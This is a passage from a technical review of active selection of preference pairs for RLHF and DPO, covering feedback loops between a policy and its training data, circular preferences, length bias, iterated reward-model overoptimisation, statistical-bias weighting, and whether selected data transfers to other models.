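Pairs chosen by InfoMax trained a reward model about as well as randomly chosen pairs, but improved the policy only a third as much. InfoMax often picked responses from small, older models because their quality is hard to predict. Labelling such a pair helps a reward model, but DPO then trains the policy to prefer a mediocre answer to a slightly worse one. Double Thompson sampling had the opposite problem, since it compared two excellent answers that hardly differed. DeltaQwen's pairs trained the policy best and the reward model worst, probably because they all show the same contrast between the same two models.

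This helps explain why choosing the most uncertain pair worked well for Asghari and colleagues and badly here. In their system, the uncertain pair trains the reward model, which then selects pairs with wide reward gaps to train the policy. The annotator has seen only a quarter of the policy's training pairs. With DPO alone, as in ActiveDPO, each labelled pair has to both improve the reward estimate and train the policy.

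The saving in labels also depends on whether they are used to train a policy or a reward model. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for the claim that one-sixth of the data is enough. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on the full set of ordinary pairs.

The saving for policies looks less impressive beside DeltaQwen, which did slightly better with no labels. However, DeltaQwen lost that lead with other training methods. With IPO, DRTS gained 15.8 points and DeltaQwen 9.8. With SimPO, another relative of DPO, DRTS gained 18.1 points, DeltaQwen 14.5 and random pairs 16.6, so careful selection added little on the full dataset.

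The pool also has to contain responses that differ widely in quality. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted it to the 15 largest models, DRTS's gain fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With only the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was still 9.0. Sixteen responses from a single policy probably differ much less in quality than responses from models of very different sizes, so a team that uses only its own policy's responses may find few pairs with large gaps. But generating responses with all 30 models took about 600 GPU-hours for some 60,000 prompts, while running the selection loop took 32.

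## How the model's influence can bias the dataset

The feedback loop between a policy and its training data involves several effects. Some can be shown by arithmetic or proof, and others have been observed in experiments. A selection rule that reduces one effect can make another worse.

### A settled policy produces fewer contrasts

Suppose a policy answers questions about symptoms in two ways. Type A gives an answer at once, and type B asks for more details first. Only a comparison between an A and a B can show directly which type annotators prefer. If the policy gives type A with probability $p$, two random answers differ in type with probability

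$$2p(1-p)$$

A selector that can choose from more responses has a better chance of finding one of each type:

| Probability of type A | Random pair shows both types | 16 responses include both types |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 81% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 15% |

The following figures are calculated rather than measured, but they show how hard it can be to reverse an early mistake. Suppose the first labels misled the policy into giving type A 99% of the time, although annotators prefer B in 55% of comparisons. About 20 of the next 1,000 random pairs would contrast the two types, and there would be only a 59% chance that B won most of them. If each pair were instead chosen from 16 responses, with a selector taking one response of each type whenever possible, about 149 pairs would contrast the types, and the chance that B won most of them would rise to 89%. Selection can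 therefore weaken the feedback loop, though here it requires generating eight times as many responses.

Whether it does so depends on the selection score. If the reference model gives both types equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, a mixed pair has an implicit reward gap of 0.46, while two answers of the same type have a gap close to zero. Selecting for large gaps will therefore pick the mixed pairs, but selecting for near ties will pick pairs of the same type and remove the few remaining contrasts.

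The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) says that model responses cluster around a few kinds of content and style, and that comparisons within a cluster provide little information. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) provides some experimental support for this. Random pairs of responses to the same prompt gave results similar to pairs chosen for their similarity, which suggests that random pairs are often too alike. Comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models. This doesn't suit DPO, because its implicit rewards leave out a constant for each prompt, which cancels only when both responses are to the same prompt.

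*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if contrasts are so strong that every rejected response is obviously bad, a reward model may learn from the labels about format or refusals but not about subtle untruths.

### The fitted reward depends on which pairs the annotator sees

In the example above, more labels would eventually reveal the preferred type. But when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted rewards depend on which pairs are chosen, even with unlimited labels. Chen and colleagues found the same problem with IPO.

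Suppose annotators prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. A group can have circular preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three people, whose rankings from best to worst are C-A-B, B-C-A and A-B-C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

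Now suppose a selector buys labels only for A against B and for B against C. A 70% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85, so the fitted rewards put A 0.85 above B and B 0.85 above C. The gap between A and C is then 1.69, which predicts that A beats C 84% of the time. The truth is 30%, but no label contradicts the prediction. Other choices of pairs put a different response first:

| Labelled pairs | Highest reward | Predicted chance that A beats C |
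|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A | 84% |
| B–C and C–A | B | 30% |
| C–A and A–B | C | 30% |
| A–B 45%, B–C 45%, C–A 10% | A | 71% |
| All three equally | None | 50% |

Using a tenth of the labels on the missing pair barely helps, because no set of rewards can explain all the preferences together, so the Bradley-Terry model can only fit a compromise between them.

Munos and colleagues proved that when pairs are drawn independently from one policy and labels are unlimited, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward reproduces each response's average chance of beating the policy's responses. If the Bradley-Terry model can't represent the preferences exactly, at least one other policy with the same possible responses leads to different rewards. A selector has more influence than this theorem covers, because it can also choose which responses are compared with each other.

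In the circular example, the loop may never settle. These are the average win rates when the policy gives one response 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, counting identical responses as a tie:

| Most common response | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 64% | 50% | 36% |
| A | 50% | 36% | 64% |
| C | 36% | 64% | 50% |

If the policy mostly gives response B, response A gets the highest reward. Once training has made A common, response C gets the highest reward, and once C is common, B does again. A team that trained only on the latest labels could repeat this cycle indefinitely and mistake each change for progress. Pooling equal numbers of labels from all three stages would give the three responses equal rewards.

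Near-duplicate responses can have a similar effect. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and simulate three kinds of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave romance the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, art received the highest average reward, although the simulated annotators' tastes had not changed.

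Their correction gives each response a weight according to how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response. Two near-copies share roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. With these weights, the average rewards for the three topics stayed about the same when the copies were added. Procaccia and colleagues proved that the weighted method is robust to near-copies and that the standard one is not. The proof assumes many verdicts on every pair, while real datasets often have one. Using the method also requires deciding what counts as the space of possible responses. They caution that one prompt doesn't show how common the problem is.

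Munos and colleagues propose removing the single reward. They train a preference model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one wins, so it can represent circular preferences. Then they look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, that policy gives A, B and C equally often. A preference model depends much less on how often each pair appears, but it still has to extrapolate to pairs unlike any in its training data.

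### Training the policy through its own data

Ordinary training treats the labelled pairs as fixed, even when the policy wrote them. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, argue that this leads to the wrong objective, because changing the reward changes the policy, which in turn changes the pairs used to fit the reward. They write the task as two nested problems:

$$\max_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs from } \pi_{\theta^*(\nu)}}\big[\log P_\nu(\text{verdict})\big], \qquad \theta^*(\nu) = \arg\max_\theta\; \text{reward of } \pi_\theta \text{ under } r_\nu$$

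The inner problem is to find the best policy for a reward with parameters $\nu$. The outer problem is to choose $\nu$ so that the reward predicts the annotator's verdicts on pairs from that policy. To improve $\nu$, the algorithm must calculate how the best policy would change if the reward changed slightly, which involves second derivatives and inverting a matrix.

Chakraborty and colleagues proved that if their algorithm has exact derivatives, its average squared gradient over $T$ updates shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. The algorithm therefore approaches a point where small changes bring no improvement, though this is not necessarily the best solution. On simulated robot tasks with a programmed annotator, it needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods, including PEBBLE. However, it requires inverting a matrix, which is infeasible for a language model with billions of parameters.

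Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, avoid the matrix by using the formula behind DPO, which gives the best policy for any reward directly. The nested problems become one objective:

$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}\,[F], \qquad F = \log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

$F$ is the log of the probability that the policy's implicit rewards had assigned to the actual verdict. The parameters $\theta$ affect this average through $F$ and through the probability of writing each pair. Applying the product rule, and using $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, gives

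$$\nabla S = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla F\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[F\, \nabla \log\big(\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The part with $\nabla F$ is the ordinary DPO update. The other part, which can be called the sampling term, changes which pairs the policy tends to write. (The preprint prints the winning response twice in this term, where the second should be the losing one.)

Ding and colleagues interpret the sampling term as encouraging diverse pairs and efficient exploration. The formula suggests a less attractive description. $F$ is close to zero when the policy predicted the verdict confidently and correctly, and very negative when it was confidently wrong. Subtracting a constant from $F$ doesn't change the average update, so only each pair's difference from the mean matters. For three equally common pairs:

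| Probability given to the actual verdict | $F$ | Difference from the mean | Effect on how often the policy writes the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −0.05 | +1.20 | Strong increase |
| 50% | −0.69 | +0.55 | Moderate increase |
| 5% | −3.00 | −1.75 | Strong decrease |

The sampling term therefore makes the policy generate more pairs that it already ranks correctly and fewer that it ranks incorrectly, which is the reverse of what a selector designed to find mistakes would do. Ding and colleagues are right that the favoured pairs contain clearly different responses, since two identical ones have an $F$ of −0.69, but clear differences are only useful to the policy if it doesn't already rank the responses correctly.

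An example with two possible responses, A and B, shows how the term can change the final policy. Suppose the reference model gives each response half the time, $\beta$ is 1, and A's true reward is 2 higher than B's. The best policy gives A 88% of the time, and ordinary DPO converges to that policy. The SAIL objective is highest when the policy gives A only about 75% of the time, because giving B more often than the best policy does produces more pairs with one A and one B, and the labels for those pairs are easier to predict than the labels for pairs of identical responses.

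*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a policy *performatively stable* if it is the best one for the conditions it creates itself, and *performatively optimal* if it is the best one after taking its own influence into account. Repeated retraining is meant to produce a stable policy. Here the stable answer is 88% and the optimal one is 75%, but the optimal answer isn't preferable because the objective rewards predictable verdicts, not good responses. Accounting for the policy's influence helps only if the objective measures what the team wants.

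SAIL can also let the policy supply some of the verdicts, which adds another term to the gradient. If the policy supplied all of them, with a predicted chance $p$ and reward gap $\hat\Delta$, the average update would be

$$p(1-p)\,\hat\Delta\,\nabla\hat\Delta$$

A pair at exactly 50% therefore stays there, while one at 70% moves higher. In practice, SAIL limits this effect by mixing in labelled data. AERO goes further by never training its ensemble on the ensemble's own labels.

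#### What the SAIL experiments found

Ding and colleagues tested three versions, using GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in the datasets. The figures for Qwen, a model with half a billion parameters, are percentage-point gains over DPO on a safety dataset. The other figures are win rates on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Source of added responses | Source of added labels | Qwen 0.5B | Phi-3 (3.8B) | Llama-3 (8B) | Extra training time |
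|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | none | – | 34.2% | 39.1% | – |
| SAIL-DDP | Dataset | Policy | +3.9 | 40.9% | 36.4% | 12% |
| SAIL-DPP | Policy | Policy | +11.6 | 46.7% | 50.4% | 86% |
| SAIL-DPR | Policy | Reward model | +11.4 | 42.3% | 47.2% | 189% |

The versions in which the policy wrote new responses improved the win rate most. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sampling term, though, because the DPO baseline trained only on the fixed dataset. Ding and colleagues didn't use iterative DPO as a main baseline because of the computation it requires, so the new responses alone may explain much of the gain. In small-scale tests of SAIL-DPP, training could become unstable when the policy supplied more than 30% of the data or when the added terms were weighted above 0.4.

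In June 2026, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, analysed when SAIL's objective is well behaved. They assume that only the last layer of the model changes during training. The objective then curves towards a single peak as long as the parameters stay within a distance $B$ of their starting values, with

$$\beta B < 0.174$$

Under the theorem's assumptions, no reward gap can exceed $2\beta B$, so within this region every predicted preference lies between about 41% and 59%. A useful policy will usually have to go beyond that range. The guarantee no longer applies outside the region, though the theorem does not show that training fails there.

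Wu and colleagues add a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, the reverse of the usual direction. They prove that, with a strong enough penalty, training converges to the modified objective's best solution within a chosen region around the starting parameters. The penalty moves that solution away from the original objective's solution, so a team gains stability but loses some accuracy.

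Reversing the penalty also helps to preserve contrasts. If the reference model gives two responses equally often and the policy gives one of them 99% of the time, the usual penalty is 0.64 and cannot exceed 0.69. The reversed penalty is 1.61 and grows without limit as the other response disappears.

Their experiments again used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with the preferred answers in the datasets. In the table, the number in brackets includes each tie as half a win.

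| Dataset and policy | DPO | SAIL | SAIL with reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Qwen 0.5B | 26% (33%) | 29% (29%) | 43% (46%) |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen 0.5B | 0% (3.5%) | 1% (5%) | 3% (12%) |
| UltraFeedback, Phi-3 | 11% (18.5%) | 15% (45%) | 30% (50%) |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3 | 22% (34%) | 23% (37.5%) | 34% (48.5%) |

SAIL's outright win rate was one to four points higher than DPO's, a much smaller improvement than the best versions achieved in the original paper. Counting ties makes SAIL look far better with Phi-3 but worse than DPO on the safety dataset. The reversed penalty gave the highest figure in every row, with or without ties, but with Phi-3 it also lost more often than plain SAIL (30% against 25%).

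### Labels record the winner but not the reason

When a policy's longer answers also tend to be its better ones, the reward model may learn that people like long answers, even if annotators preferred those answers because they were correct. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if many preferred responses share a feature such as detail or a polite tone, a Bradley-Terry reward model may reward that feature even where it is irrelevant.

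Suppose a policy writes a long explanation when it knows the answer and a short guess when it doesn't. The annotator cares only about correctness, so the long correct answer always beats the short wrong one. If the reward model gives credit separately for correctness and for length, these labels reveal only the total. A fit with the usual preference for small weights splits a total of 4 equally:

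| Answer | Credit for correctness | Credit for length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Short and correct | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Long and wrong | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Short and wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward model now gives a long wrong answer the same reward as a short correct one. With $\beta$ at 1, training on this reward multiplies the odds of a long answer over an equally correct short one by about 7.4. Training longer on the same kind of labels won't fix the mistake, because the reward fits every label perfectly.

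If the reward model overvalues length, the policy will write more long answers, including wrong ones. Comparisons between long correct and long wrong answers can teach the reward model to give correctness more weight. But if short answers become rare, few comparisons will pair a long answer with a short one, so the reward model can continue to overvalue length.

A label on a short correct answer against a long wrong one would separate the effects of length and correctness. Selection by coverage would choose such a pair if the pool contained one. After 100 labels on long correct answers against short wrong ones, APO's score (with $\lambda$ at 1) is 0.10 for another pair of that kind and 1.41 for a short correct answer against a long wrong one. A rule that favours near ties would also choose the higher-scoring pair, since the predicted chance of either answer being preferred is 50%. Long correct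 answers against short wrong ones would keep being chosen under a rule that favours large gaps, although that rule was better at preserving contrasts in the example with symptoms.

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that preference training can strengthen undesirable behaviours that accompany a model's better answers, and that existing remedies do not fully prevent this without making the answers worse.

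*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists remedies for length bias, such as a length penalty and separate scores for different qualities. A length penalty needs careful tuning because people sometimes want more detail. It also works only against a bias someone has already noticed.

### Repeated rounds can also correct mistakes

The loop can also help, because a policy that learns to exploit a flaw in the reward model will show that flaw in its next responses, and new labels can correct it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured this over four rounds. In each round, a small Pythia policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts and a larger reward model labelled them. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on the labels and used it to train the policy with PPO. They treated the larger model's scores as the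 true reward.

After one round, pushing the policy beyond a KL divergence of about 200 drove its true reward below zero. After four rounds, the true reward stayed positive at the same divergence. The small reward model's scores came closer to the true ones in each round, but the gains levelled off after three rounds and some overoptimisation remained.

How the team reused earlier labels made a large difference. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. A sample from all rounds, equal in size to the newest set of labels, was only slightly better than the newest labels alone, so most of the benefit probably came from having more labels. The team has already paid for the earlier labels, so keeping them requires only extra training.

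Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable way to train the policy. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which would also make the responses in new data more alike. Starting from a blend of earlier policies improved results on average but did not fix the worst runs. The experiment used random pairs and models far smaller than current ones, so it does not show how selecting pairs would change these results.

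### Skewed topics and how to correct for them

Selection also changes how much of the training data covers each topic. In *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) call the resulting error statistical bias. If a program picks difficult examples, their average loss overstates the average loss on the whole pool, and training lowers their average instead of the pool's.

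Their correction gives each example a weight that depends on its chance of selection. For a pool of $N$ comparisons and a budget of $M$ labels, the comparison chosen at step $m$ gets the weight

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

where $q_m$ is the probability with which the program chose it at that step. When the pool is much larger than the budget, this is close to $1/(Nq_m)$, the chance under random selection divided by the actual chance. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the weighted average loss equals the true average in expectation, for any fixed model, if every remaining comparison always has some chance of selection.

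Take a pool of 10,000 comparisons, of which 1,000 are about law, and a budget of 100 labels. A selector makes each legal comparison nine times as likely to be chosen as any other:

| | Legal | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool | 10% | 90% |
| Expected labels | 50 | 50 |
| Approximate weight | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Weighted share of the labels | 10% | 90% |
| Average loss | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The average loss over the pool is 0.45. The unweighted labels give an estimate of 0.65, and the weighted ones give 0.45. Unequal weights can make an estimate noisier. For a quantity unrelated to the selection, these 100 labels give an estimate about as precise as 61 equally weighted ones would. But if the selector favours examples with a high loss, the weighted estimate can be more precise than one from randomly chosen examples.

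Correcting the bias did not always produce a better model. Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights clearly helped in linear regression, but neural networks that classified images of digits and clothing did about as well with the weights as without them, or slightly worse. Large networks tend to overfit, which makes their training loss too low, while selecting difficult examples makes it too high. These errors partly cancel, so removing only one can increase the total error.

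These networks had about 80,000 parameters, so the result may not carry over to language models, but it is a good reason to test the weights before relying on them in training. A team may also want the skew. If it chose more legal prompts because legal mistakes are serious, the weights would undo that choice. The weights can also restore only the proportions of the candidate pool, so they cannot make up for a kind of response that the policy never wrote.

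#### Why top-score selection cannot be corrected

Most of the selectors described so far always take the highest-scoring candidate. They select it with probability 1 and every other candidate with probability 0, so the labelled comparisons carry no information about the loss on the rest. If a selector in the legal example drew only legal comparisons, each with equal probability, the estimated loss would be about 0.09 instead of 0.45 even with the weights, because the other 90% of the pool would contribute nothing.

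Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to give every comparison a chance of being labelled. The program can turn the scores into probabilities and sample comparisons from them, so that those with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. Or it can choose a comparison at random with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise take the one with the top score.

The second option satisfies the theorem but can waste most of the labels. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1 and the same pool and budget, about 90 labels would go to top-scoring comparisons and have weights near zero. The other ten would have weights of about 10 each, so the corrected average would depend almost entirely on ten random labels. Probabilities that rise gradually with the score avoid this but make the selection less focused.

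#### Random labels for training and for auditing

A simpler safeguard is to choose some of the comparisons at random and train on them without weights. If 20% of the labels in the legal example were random, the expected legal share would fall from 50% to 42%. That is still far from the pool's 10%, but random selection guarantees every topic some labels, whatever the scores. Hu and colleagues' robots did worse with random queries from old behaviour, but here the queries would come from the current pool. Random labels do little for vanishing contrasts, because when the policy gives one type of response 99% of the time, only 2% of random pairs contain both types.

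Random labels are probably more valuable as an audit set that the team never trains on. The average over this set is an unbiased estimate for the pool and needs no weights. With 200 labels, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 3.2 points, which is small enough to reveal a large decline. But only about 20 of those labels would be for legal comparisons, and their standard error would be about 10 points, so a rare but important topic needs its own random sample. Farquhar and colleagues also recommend their weights for evaluation, where overfitting is no longer a concern, so a team could use the model to help choose the audit comparisons too, as long as it recorded the selection probabilities.

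An audit that uses only the current policy's responses can still miss the reward model's reliance on a habit that accompanies quality. In the length example, the reward model would be perfectly accurate when comparing long correct answers with short wrong ones, but no better than chance when comparing short correct answers with long wrong ones. The audit therefore also needs responses from other sources, such as people or other models, in which length and correctness vary independently.

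## Whether data selected for one model serves another

Teams often keep a labelled dataset longer than the model that helped choose it, because labels are expensive and better models appear every few months. Selection reduces labelling by skipping comparisons that would barely improve the current model. The next model may need those comparisons, so the more closely a selection fits one model, the less reason there is to expect it to suit another.

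Suppose the first model is good at law and poor at medicine, so its selector puts 90 of 100 labels on medicine. A successor that is good at medicine and poor at law then gets only ten labels on law, while random choice from a pool split evenly between the two subjects would have supplied about 50. Lin and colleagues found that two copies of Gemma-2B did best on different subsets, which suggests that the data models need can differ in this way.

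Preference data also depend on the first model because it usually wrote the responses. The pairs are then off-policy for the successor however they are selected, even at random.

### One model selects and another learns

In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested transfer between models on two older language tasks. For text classification, they used a support vector machine (SVM), a convolutional network (CNN) and a recurrent network (LSTM) on four datasets of reviews, sentences and questions. For finding names in text, they used a conditional random field (a statistical tagging model) and a neural network.

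Lowell and colleagues used each model in turn as the selector. It started with a random 2.5% of the pool, then repeatedly selected the examples on which its predictions were most uncertain and retrained with their labels added. They then trained every model on every selector's data and compared the results with training on a random sample of the same size. They averaged results over ten runs and tried three selection rules, based on the model's own uncertainty, disagreement in a committee of ten models, and disagreement between one model's repeated predictions with dropout.

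In classification, training a model on its own selections beat training it on random data in 39 of 64 cases, while training it on another model's selections did so in only 48 of 128. The LSTM benefited least often from other models' selections, which beat random data in 9 of 40 cases. On the Subjectivity dataset, with a fifth of the pool labelled, the LSTM reached 87.6% accuracy when trained on examples chosen by its own uncertainty, 86.7% when trained on random examples and 85.8% when trained on the CNN's choices.

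Many of the differences are about this small. The largest loss was on customer reviews, again with a fifth of the pool labelled and with committees as selectors:

| Model trained | Random data | SVM committee's data | CNN committee's data | LSTM committee's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 73.6% | 73.8% | 72.6% | 65.7% |
| CNN | 74.1% | 74.9% | 74.9% | 65.2% |
| LSTM | 68.0% | 66.3% | 66.4% | 65.4% |

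The CNN lost almost nine points when trained on the data the LSTM committee selected. But that data was also worse than random data for the LSTM, so the main problem was poor selection rather than a mismatch between the models.

On the name-finding task, data chosen by either model generally helped both, perhaps because a sentence with unusual names is informative for almost any model. Lowell and colleagues concluded that a team can't tell in advance whether selection will help, and can't check afterwards whether it did without labelling a fairly large random sample, which uses up the labels that selection was meant to save.

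### Transfer between transformers

Those models differ greatly in design, whereas most language models now share the transformer architecture. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, repeated the test with BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three transformers with 110 to 125 million parameters. They used four classification datasets and three selection rules, collected 1,500 labels in batches of 50, and ran every combination from 20 different starting sets.

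The main measure was the area under the learning curve, which reflects performance at every budget. The table counts the combinations that did significantly better or worse than randomly selected data.

| Selector and trained model | Labels counted | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | All 1,500 | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| Different | All 1,500 | 40 | 15 | 17 |
| The same | After the first 500 | 33 | 2 | 1 |
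| Different | After the first 500 | 56 | 11 | 5 |

Transfer was therefore risky mainly when there were few labels. The selection rule also mattered. Choosing the examples with the most uncertain predictions did worse than random selection in 11 of 24 transfers, while BADGE, which picks varied examples with large expected gradients, did worse in only two. It is mildly encouraging that ActiveDPO also combines gradients with coverage, but Lin and colleagues trained only the model that selected the data, so they did not test transfer.

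To explain the failures, Jelenić and colleagues measured how differently two models would have selected, batch by batch. They call this the *acquisition sequence mismatch*:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|B_t|}\;\min_{\text{pairings}}\;\sum_{i} d(a_i, b_i)$$

$T$ is the number of batches and $|B_t|$ is the size of batch $t$. The formula pairs each example $a_i$ from one model's batch with an example $b_i$ from the other's, using the pairing with the smallest total distance. The distance $d$ compares the examples' average word vectors, so different sentences with similar words count as close.

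Two models can end up with identical datasets and still have a nonzero mismatch, because the mismatch is measured batch by batch. Suppose one model picks examples $p$ and $q$ and then $r$ and $s$, while the other picks $r$ and $s$ first. If $p$ is 0.4 from $r$ and 0.6 from $s$, and $q$ is 0.7 from $r$ and 0.3 from $s$, the best pairing matches $p$ with $r$ and $q$ with $s$. The average distance is then 0.35 in each batch, so the mismatch is 0.35. Selection by uncertainty behaved somewhat like this, in that different models chose similar datasets in different orders. This may be why its transfers improved with more labels.

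Lower mismatch was associated with better transfer on all four datasets, but the rank correlations were weak, from −0.11 to −0.38. The measure is also hard to use to predict transfer in advance, because after the first batch the successor's choices depend on the labels for its earlier choices, and the team would have to buy any of those labels it did not already have.

### Why correct weights do not restore a random sample

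In *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, van Tulder and Loog (2022) call a dataset reusable if a model that did not select it is expected to do at least as well on it as on a random sample. Weights based on selection probabilities can correct the average loss, but van Tulder and Loog explain why this does not make a selected dataset suitable for every model. Weights change how much each example counts, but they can't add detail where the selector took few examples.

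The demonstration has two large groups of examples in the middle and a tiny group, with 1% of the data, on each side. A linear classifier, which draws one dividing line, can't classify the tiny groups correctly, so it mostly selects examples near the boundary between the large ones. A more flexible successor could learn all four groups, but the selected data includes few examples from the tiny ones. The successor did better with random data than with the selected data, especially at small labelling budgets.

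Suppose the team buys 500 labels and the selector picks comparisons from one tiny group at a fifth of the random rate. Random choice gives five labels from that group on average and misses it less than 1% of the time. The selector gives one label on average, with a weight of five, and misses the group 37% of the time. The weighted count is correct on average, but whenever the selector misses the group, the successor has no labels from it to learn from.

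Large weights can also increase error by giving a rare example too much influence. On another constructed dataset, which had scattered outliers, the successor's error was 2.1% with weighted selections and 1.6% with random data. On four existing datasets, van Tulder and Loog found that weighted selections were only sometimes reusable and that removing the weights often helped.

They also looked for conditions that would guarantee reuse on every problem. The selector must be able to represent every solution the successor could learn, and the successor must be able to represent the selector's best solution. Even these conditions are not sufficient with limited data, and the one sufficient condition they found requires the two models to be almost the same. A new language model can usually learn things its predecessor could not, so a predecessor used as the selector fails the first condition.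 Reuse may still work in that case, but it is not guaranteed.

### Tests on modern language models

Classification has fixed labels and single inputs, so these results may not carry over to comparisons. More recent tests use language models, but some concern instruction data, which pairs each prompt with one answer to imitate.

*Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (Zhang, Wang and Li, 2026) used Qwen3-8B to select 1,000 of 50,000 instruction examples, then reused the selections on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. The scores measure how much fine-tuning reduced the loss on unseen data, so a negative score means the model got worse.

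| How the examples were ranked | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B, with Qwen's selections |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.549 | 0.076 |
| Measured benefit to Qwen | 0.603 | −0.203 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 0.548 | −0.238 |
| Prediction error (EL2N) | 0.567 | −0.244 |
| Coverage of the pool (facility location) | 0.554 | −0.016 |

Several rules had hardly helped Qwen, yet the examples they selected made Llama worse. With 5,000 examples, the first three selection rules did less harm, but their scores were still negative. The proportions of mathematics, dialogue and other subjects transferred better than the rankings of individual examples. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise keeping the proportions and recomputing the rankings for the new model.

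Data selected for one model sometimes worked for another. The data one paper's method selected for Qwen also worked on Llama-3.1-8B, where it beat an even split between subjects. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found subsets with Qwen2.5-1.5B and reused them on the 7B model of the same family. The two models' rankings of the subsets had a correlation of 0.82, so a subset that was good for one was usually good for the other.

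Qi and colleagues ran the closest test on preference data. They kept the 10% of labelled pairs with the smallest signed reward gaps, computing the gaps with three different models, and trained a reward model from Gemma-2-2b-it on each selection. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a set of comparisons for testing reward models.

| Source of the reward gaps | Pairs used | Overall | Reasoning |
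|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 10% | 75.9% | 61.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 10% | 74.9% | 61.4% |
| Tulu 3 | 10% | 75.0% | 61.0% |
| None (random choice) | 10% | 71.9% | 63.4% |
| None (full dataset) | 100% | 78.1% | 83.5% |

All three selections beat random choice overall. Selecting with Gemma 2, the model that was then trained, had no advantage over selecting with the other two. Qi and colleagues think pairs that are difficult for one model are generally difficult for all, though similar scores do not prove that the subsets were similar. All three selections also did slightly worse than random choice on reasoning, so agreement between selectors does not rule out a shared weakness.

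However, the selectors were filtering comparisons that had already been labelled, so they could all use the annotator's verdicts. This probably made their choices more alike than they would have been before labelling.

Melikidze and colleagues selected response pairs before labelling them, and released their ActiveUltraFeedback datasets. The ensemble that chose the pairs was separate from the reward models and policies they trained, so good results did not require the trained model to choose its own data. But all the trained models started from the same Tulu 3 model, so the experiment does not compare how the data works for different starting models. Their best selection rules are also designed to pick pairs with a large difference in quality between the two responses, which depends less on the particular model than a policy's gradients or uncertainty do.

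A harder test would use one policy's gradients to select unlabelled pairs for labelling, then train two copies of a different policy, one on those pairs and the other on an equal number of labelled random pairs from the same pool. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Melikidze and colleagues ran this comparison.

### When a successor cancels the saving

Suppose a model needs 10,000 random labels to reach a target, a selector reaches it with 5,000, and each label costs a dollar. The selector saves $5,000, and each selected label is worth two random ones to that model. Now a successor arrives that would also need 10,000 random labels. Had the team chosen randomly from the start, it could reuse the original 10,000 and buy nothing more. With 5,000 selected labels, it has to make up any shortfall with random ones:

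| Value of a selected label to the successor, in random labels | Extra labels | Total cost for both models | Saving compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 1.5 | 2,500 | $7,500 | $2,500 |
| 1 | 5,000 | $10,000 | None |
| 0.5 | 7,500 | $12,500 | −$2,500 |

If selection halves the number of labels needed, the saving disappears when the selected labels lose half their value for another model, because they are then no better than random ones. In general, a selector that saves a fraction $s$ of the labels loses its advantage when the labels lose the same fraction of their value, so a 10% loss cancels a 10% saving. Oh and colleagues found little or no saving even for the original model, which would leave little or nothing to offset a loss on the next one.

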